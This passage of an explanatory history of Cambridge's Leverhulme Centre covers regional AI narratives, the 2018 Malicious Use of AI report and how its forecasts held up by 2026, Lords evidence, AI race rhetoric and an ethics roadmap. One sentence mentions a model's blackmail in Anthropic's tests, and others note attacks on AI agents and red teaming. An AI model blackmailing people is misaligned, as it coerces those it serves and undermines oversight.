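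Religion was less prominent at the workshop than a Western reader might expect. The only question that explicitly connected AI with Islam was whether a driverless car could comply with Sharia, and nobody answered it. Participants talked far more about inequality and what the team called the "technology desert", a Western image of the region as short of resources and ideas. Dihal and colleagues argued that people in the region had partly absorbed this image. The team saw more chance of original visions in Egypt, Tunisia and Jordan, where technology depends on small companies and local initiatives, than in the rich Gulf states that hire Western designers for their flagship projects.

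Participants in Cairo discussed three short stories by Arab women that focus on technologies other than humanoid robots. One is about a map application that helps Palestinian women move around safely. In another, Syrians rebuild their country from memories stored on chips implanted in refugees. The third is about an Egyptian government database of sexual harassment and the ethics of collecting such information. These are close to the stories about everyday technology that the 2018 team had wanted, although three stories can't show what the wider public reads.

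The Cairo team concluded that narratives significantly influence the future of AI in the region, but less explicitly than in English-speaking countries. To find this influence, they looked beyond books and films to online communities and start-up culture. This broad approach makes the claim hard to test, because almost any shared hope about technology then counts as evidence for it.

Discussion in the African workshops moved even further from fiction. Teagle (2021), in *African narratives in the future of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Chenai Chair, a digital policy researcher, thought people across the continent usually present AI as a solution to local problems, and warned against accepting this uncritically. Some scholars feared, for example, that Zimbabwe was giving valuable facial data to Chinese developers for too little in return. Bayo Adekanmbi of the telecoms company MTN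 Nigeria wanted Africa to become "datavorous", with the systems to turn much more of its own data into useful knowledge. The philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem proposed ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that emphasises the ties between people, as a basis for a shared global account of AI.

These participants disagreed about how eagerly African countries should adopt AI. They worried about who owns the data and who gains from it, rather than about killer robots. Many British respondents to the "Scary Robots" survey had a similar worry, that companies and governments would ignore them. The workshops can't show how common such views are, because the organisers chose experts as speakers.

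### Japan's doubts about AI

Recent surveys suggest that Japan's friendly robot stories have not made its people especially enthusiastic about AI. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, a March 2026 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, drew on Ipsos polling of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. The Japanese respondents were strikingly pessimistic on several questions. They had little confidence that AI would improve their lives or their society, and their answers were closer to those from several Western countries than to the optimistic ones from elsewhere in Asia. Japanese respondents had been even more pessimistic in 2022.

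The article suggests three causes: a poor economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and little experience of using AI. Only about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30% to 55% in other countries with comparable data. The foundation acknowledged that distrust could also lead to inexperience, since people who distrust AI have less reason to try it. In a 2023 poll, nearly 70% of people wanted stricter regulation of AI development.

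These results are evidence against the idea that stories like Doraemon lead directly to public trust. They also undermine the Tokyo exercise's division between East and West, because Japan and China fall on opposite sides. Liu's 2018 remark about Asian enthusiasm fits the Chinese answers much better than the Japanese ones.

However, the surveys don't refute the team's description of Japanese fiction. Ipsos asked about AI in general, including its effect on jobs, and people can like fictional robots while expecting real AI to make their work less secure. Japanese people might also be more pessimistic without those stories, but opinion polls can't test that. To test the influence of fiction, researchers would need to compare people within Japan who grew up with different stories but had similar jobs, incomes and trust in institutions.

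## What part did the Centre play in the misuse report and in public policy?

The Leverhulme Centre had a minor part in the misuse report and a larger one in advising Parliament. The report, by Cambridge and Oxford researchers outside the narratives team, considered how people might misuse AI. It came out in February 2018, several months before the Royal Society's report.

### A workshop in Oxford

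The misuse report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm others. It began with a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. The Leverhulme Centre organised the workshop with CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it and became the report's first two authors.

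The participants included specialists in cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. They spent the first day on possible attacks and defences. On the second day a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. The authors then did further research and sent a draft to all the participants and other experts.

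Only one of the report's 26 authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave the Leverhulme Centre as an affiliation, and he listed CSER before it. He is sixteenth in the author list, which is in order of contribution. The cover names five organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, the AI company OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Neither the cover nor the university's press announcement mentions the Leverhulme Centre. The Centre helped to start the project, but CSER did most of Cambridge's work on it.

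### What the authors expected

The report covers technology that already existed in 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or that could plausibly exist within five years. It starts from the premise that AI is a dual-use technology, meaning the same system can be used for good or harm. Facial recognition software, for example, can sort holiday photographs or help a weapon find a person.

Brundage and colleagues expected three changes. Existing threats would expand, because AI can do work that used to require an attacker's time and skill. More people could then attack more targets, more often. New threats would also appear, including attacks that humans could not manage unaided, such as directing thousands of small drones, and attacks that exploit weaknesses in the defenders' own AI systems. Finally, attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

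Fraud by email illustrates the first change. A criminal could send one crude message to thousands of people or spend hours tailoring a message to a single victim. If software does the tailoring, the criminal can send thousands of people a message tailored to each of them.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divides the threats into digital, physical and political ones. Digital threats include automated hacking and voice imitation. Physical threats include attacks with drones or through driverless cars. The political threats are mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and convincing fake videos. These worried the authors most in authoritarian states, but they thought democracies would also find it harder to hold truthful public debates.

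"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should consider misuse when they choose what to study, and should warn the people it might affect. The field should borrow methods from computer security, such as "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

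One of the smaller proposals in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* resembled the Leverhulme Centre's other work. It called for a story about AI that balanced the technology's promise with its risks. The report called both the "robot apocalypse" and the "automation boon" inadequate, and suggested that "dual use" might be better.

The evidence for all this was mostly expert judgement. The authors could point to rapid technical progress, such as the best image recognition systems improving from about 70% accuracy to 98%. They acknowledged that many of their concerns about cyberattacks were still hypothetical and that they disagreed among themselves about much of the subject.

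The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, was less restrained than the misuse report itself. It extended the forecast from five years to a decade and called the threat a "clear and present danger", beneath a photograph of a military drone in Afghanistan. The announcement also fitted the narratives team's broad definition of an AI narrative, and it was a rather frightening one. Later that year the Royal Society report warned that exaggerated fears could distort public debate.

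### Should researchers publish everything?

Machine learning researchers usually put their results online, often with the code, so that others can build on them. In their most contentious proposal, Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication or withhold a result altogether. Computer security has a similar custom, in which someone who finds a serious flaw normally gives the software's maker time to fix it before announcing it. Brundage and colleagues suggested assessing the risks of some papers before publication and sharing certain results only with trusted organisations. They also considered "central access", in which customers use an AI system through its provider without receiving its technical details.

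Parliament had heard a version of this idea before the misuse report appeared. According to *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre suggested in November 2017 that about 1% of AI research should remain unpublished because the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits. The committee noted that this would go against many researchers' preference for openness.

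It put the suggestion to two security specialists. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, agreed that researchers had a duty to guard against obvious misuse, but preferred guidelines to fixed rules. He compared AI with 3D printing, which people can use to make illegal guns but has also led to major medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College also favoured guidelines, and pointed to the rewards software companies pay to people who report flaws privately.

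Brundage and colleagues had an answer to much of this. They accepted that science benefits from openness and did not propose a fixed rule. They warned companies not to use security as an excuse for protecting commercial secrets, and wanted anyone who restricted publication to explain why publicly. They also doubted that secrecy would be enough, since a determined and well-funded attacker could steal the code. They saw governments' attempts to control the export of cryptography as a precedent to avoid, or at least to treat very cautiously.

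This reply makes the proposal sound reasonable, but it leaves open who would identify the dangerous 1%, and how. A reviewer would have to foresee the uses of a technique before anyone had tried them. Central access has fared better, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now offer their best models this way. But they have an obvious commercial reason to do so, which makes the practice poor evidence that concern about misuse changed the industry.

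The Lords committee did not adopt the 1% proposal. It recommended instead that universities and research councils require applicants for AI funding to explain how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it. This requirement is closer to what Briers and Hankin wanted, and it would apply before the research begins.

### Two forecasts in 2026

The report's broadest forecast was that malicious use of AI would grow as AI spread through society. The forecast had no figures, so almost any increase would confirm it. The report's claims about computer security are easier to check.

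The misuse report predicted that AI would help attackers find and exploit flaws in software. In 2017 there was little firm evidence that this was happening. The Lords committee cited a poll in which 62% of attendees at a security conference said they believed hackers already used machine learning, but the poll measured only opinion. By 2026 AI was certainly finding flaws. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, while the share of flaws that attackers exploited remained near 1.4%.

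Flaws found with AI's help were no more likely than others to be exploited. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 of them in the first half of the year and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. This is far from the "epidemic of intelligent computer viruses" that Brundage and colleagues thought possible. But the number of flaws has doubled while the share exploited has stayed steady, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many. The figures also don't show how many attackers used AI, and they omit undetected attacks.

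The second forecast, that AI systems would themselves become targets, has come true. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited AI agents, tools for building models, and the gateways companies use to connect to AI services. But these are products built around AI models, and many of the attacks may have exploited ordinary programming errors. The report focused more on weaknesses peculiar to machine learning, such as images altered to fool a recognition system.

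They also hoped that software companies would use AI to find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic has tried this on a large scale with Project Glasswing, but fixes have lagged behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) described a VulnCheck review of the project's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. The misuse report had anticipated part of this difficulty, predicting that governments and large companies would defend themselves first, while individuals, small firms and poorer states would depend on protection that others built into common products.

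The misuse report deliberately covers only cases in which somebody sets out to harm somebody else, so it is not a complete survey of AI's dangers. It excludes accidents, biased algorithms, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety, though it calls this last kind of threat "real, important, and urgent". The blackmail in Anthropic's later tests would also fall outside its scope, because no person asked the model to do it.

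### Evidence to the House of Lords

The Lords appointed their committee in June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI, and both Cambridge centres sent written evidence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) says that Cave wrote most of the Leverhulme Centre's submission, with help from staff at both centres. Simon Beard wrote CSER's evidence, which discussed who would gain from AI, whether future systems could cause a catastrophe, and how government action might make matters better or worse.

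On 16 November 2017, six of the committee's thirteen members visited the Leverhulme Centre, where three members of the narratives team spoke to them. Dillon called science fiction a "repository of thought experiments" and argued that incompetent machines, or ones whose values did not match society's, were a more serious concern than malevolent ones. Dihal said that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that are supposed to stop robots from harming people, had influenced real regulations in the US Navy, although the plots of Asimov's stories usually depend on the laws' flaws. Singler described a series of short films about AI that her team had released with surveys to gather public opinion.

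In its entry for the 2021 national research assessment, Cambridge quoted the committee's chairman as calling the team's contribution "revelatory". The chairman added that members had not previously considered the effect of fiction on public perceptions in such a way. The entry's supporting evidence includes a letter from the chairman dated five days after the visit. The team also sent the committee further written evidence. Cambridge described the committee's chapter on public understanding of AI as following from the team's evidence.

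That chapter's text gives this only limited support. The committee opens the chapter by complaining that AI in popular culture is "light-years away" from the mundane reality, and says a non-specialist could be forgiven for picturing a humanoid robot. These are the Centre's themes, but the passages on public narratives cite other witnesses, including the Royal Society, and never the Centre. One of those witnesses, Will Slocombe, had spoken at the narratives project's first workshop, so some of the project's thinking may have reached the committee indirectly. Many AI researchers also told the committee that Hollywood and the press had frightened the public, so its members could easily have reached their view without visiting Cambridge.

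The witnesses disagreed about what to do. Some AI researchers wanted public engagement to build trust and prevent a backlash like the one against GM crops. Others replied that some uses of AI would not deserve trust. David Edgerton, a historian of technology, warned the government against trying to make people embrace changes "dictated from above". The committee concluded that ministers should not interfere in reporting or promote an entirely positive view of AI, but should build public confidence in using it and explain the risks. This advice is compatible with the Centre's work, but the chapter doesn't show that it came from the Centre.

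The Centre's clearest appearance in the body of the committee's report is the suggestion about withholding 1% of research, which concerns misuse rather than stories. The credit for this suggestion is uncertain. The committee's notes of the visit list the three speakers on misuse, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Martina Kunz, as being at CSER, but CSER's account of its own written evidence places Kunz at the Leverhulme Centre. The two centres shared many staff, so it is understandable that the committee mixed them up.

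Cambridge also claimed an effect on the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government. The council's chair said that it had a working group on "narratives", and that her contact with the AI Narratives project had directly influenced the group's creation. She was in a good position to know, but she was also close to the project. She had co-founded CogX, a technology festival where its members spoke, and had drawn on their research for a book. She also said that the research contributed to government policy on AI. This is harder to assess because Cambridge named no policy that changed, and did not describe the working group's activities, in its entry.

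Most of the evidence for the project's political influence comes from testimonials like these. Universities select them to support their case in an assessment that affects their public funding. The testimonials show that senior people listened to the Centre and valued what they heard. Evidence that a decision changed would be more persuasive, but the committee's chapter contains none.

### The "AI race"

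During the Lords' visit, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also warned of an arms race in AI. They wanted countries to cooperate, but were not optimistic about international restrictions. A paper on the subject by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave is dated the day before the visit.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) took up one of the dangers that the misuse report had excluded. They observed that people increasingly described AI development as a race, sometimes a military one. The description had some basis in fact, since companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers and China had announced ambitious plans to lead the field. They considered the risks of describing AI development as a race separately from the risks of an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governments to neglect oversight, or could make conflict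 more likely.

The story of an AI race can help to cause one. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to hurry, and its haste gives the rival a reason to do the same. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore looked for ways to describe the pursuit of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration, and discussed what researchers could do. Their paper connects the Centre's interests in AI narratives and security by treating a phrase in political speeches as a narrative that could affect security.

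The paper shared the prize for best paper at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of leading AI firms, sponsored the award, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Best Paper Award*. The Leverhulme Centre had joined the Partnership by then. Researchers continued to cite the paper, as in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), but politicians did not take its advice about language. The US government called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the race*, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the plan when discussing the danger of such a race.

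Later writers developed the argument against racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above human level, could gain lasting power over the others. It argues that racing would be bad even for the likely winner. A country might have reason to race if its opponent were certain to do so, but the paper argues that such certainty is implausible, partly because deterrence and cooperation can change the opponent's behaviour.

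Brundage, the first author of the misuse report, also wrote about this danger in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warning that competition was already leading developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Sarah Kreps disagreed in the same collection, arguing that faster development could make the world more stable because much of the danger came from the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments might misjudge one another.

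If Kreps is right, slowing down has a drawback that critics of racing need to consider. But her argument assumes that the uncertainty will end when AGI arrives, and governments might still disagree about what a new system could do or who controlled it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about corner-cutting looks sound. Their point about rhetoric is harder to prove, because rivalry over money, talent and military power might have produced much the same competition even if nobody had called it a race.

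### A roadmap for AI ethics

The Centre's other policy work dealt with less dramatic problems. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds research on social policy, commissioned five of the Centre's researchers to recommend priorities for the study of AI ethics. It wanted the results to guide the Ada Lovelace Institute, which it had recently set up to make data and AI work for society. For *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 100 academic papers, along with policy documents and press articles, and held three workshops with at least twenty experts at each. Cave and Dihal were co-authors.

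By then governments, companies and researchers had published many lists of ethical principles, and they broadly agreed that AI should be fair, respect privacy and be explainable. The team thought this agreement useful but shallow, because people meant different things by the same words and paid too little attention to conflicts between values. They also lacked evidence about what the technology could do, how it affected people, and what different groups of the public thought of it. The team cited the Lords committee's report, which proposed five principles for a shared ethical framework, as an example of the approach based on principles. The committee had made this proposal months after the Centre advised it.

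The roadmap's main contribution is its attention to tensions between values. It singles out four:

- Algorithms may make decisions more accurate but treat some people unfairly.
- Personalised digital services may weaken solidarity and citizenship.
- Using more data may improve public services at the expense of privacy.
- Automation may make life convenient but reduce people's dignity and chances to develop their abilities.

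Whittlestone and colleagues wanted researchers to find out which of these conflicts are real. Sometimes a practical solution removes the problem. A hospital may be able to learn what it needs from anonymous records, for example. In other cases two values do conflict, and somebody has to decide which matters more. A list that endorses both accuracy and fairness doesn't help an official who must choose between them.

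This criticism of such lists is fair, and the four tensions give researchers something definite to investigate. The roadmap is less helpful on who should choose when no practical solution exists. The team recommended studying the views of different groups, especially marginalised ones, and seeking consensus where possible, but it focused on research and left most questions of regulation to later work. It also read only English-language literature and set aside solutions that would require radical political change. The Nuffield Foundation funded the work, and its chief executive was one of the reviewers and wrote the foreword.
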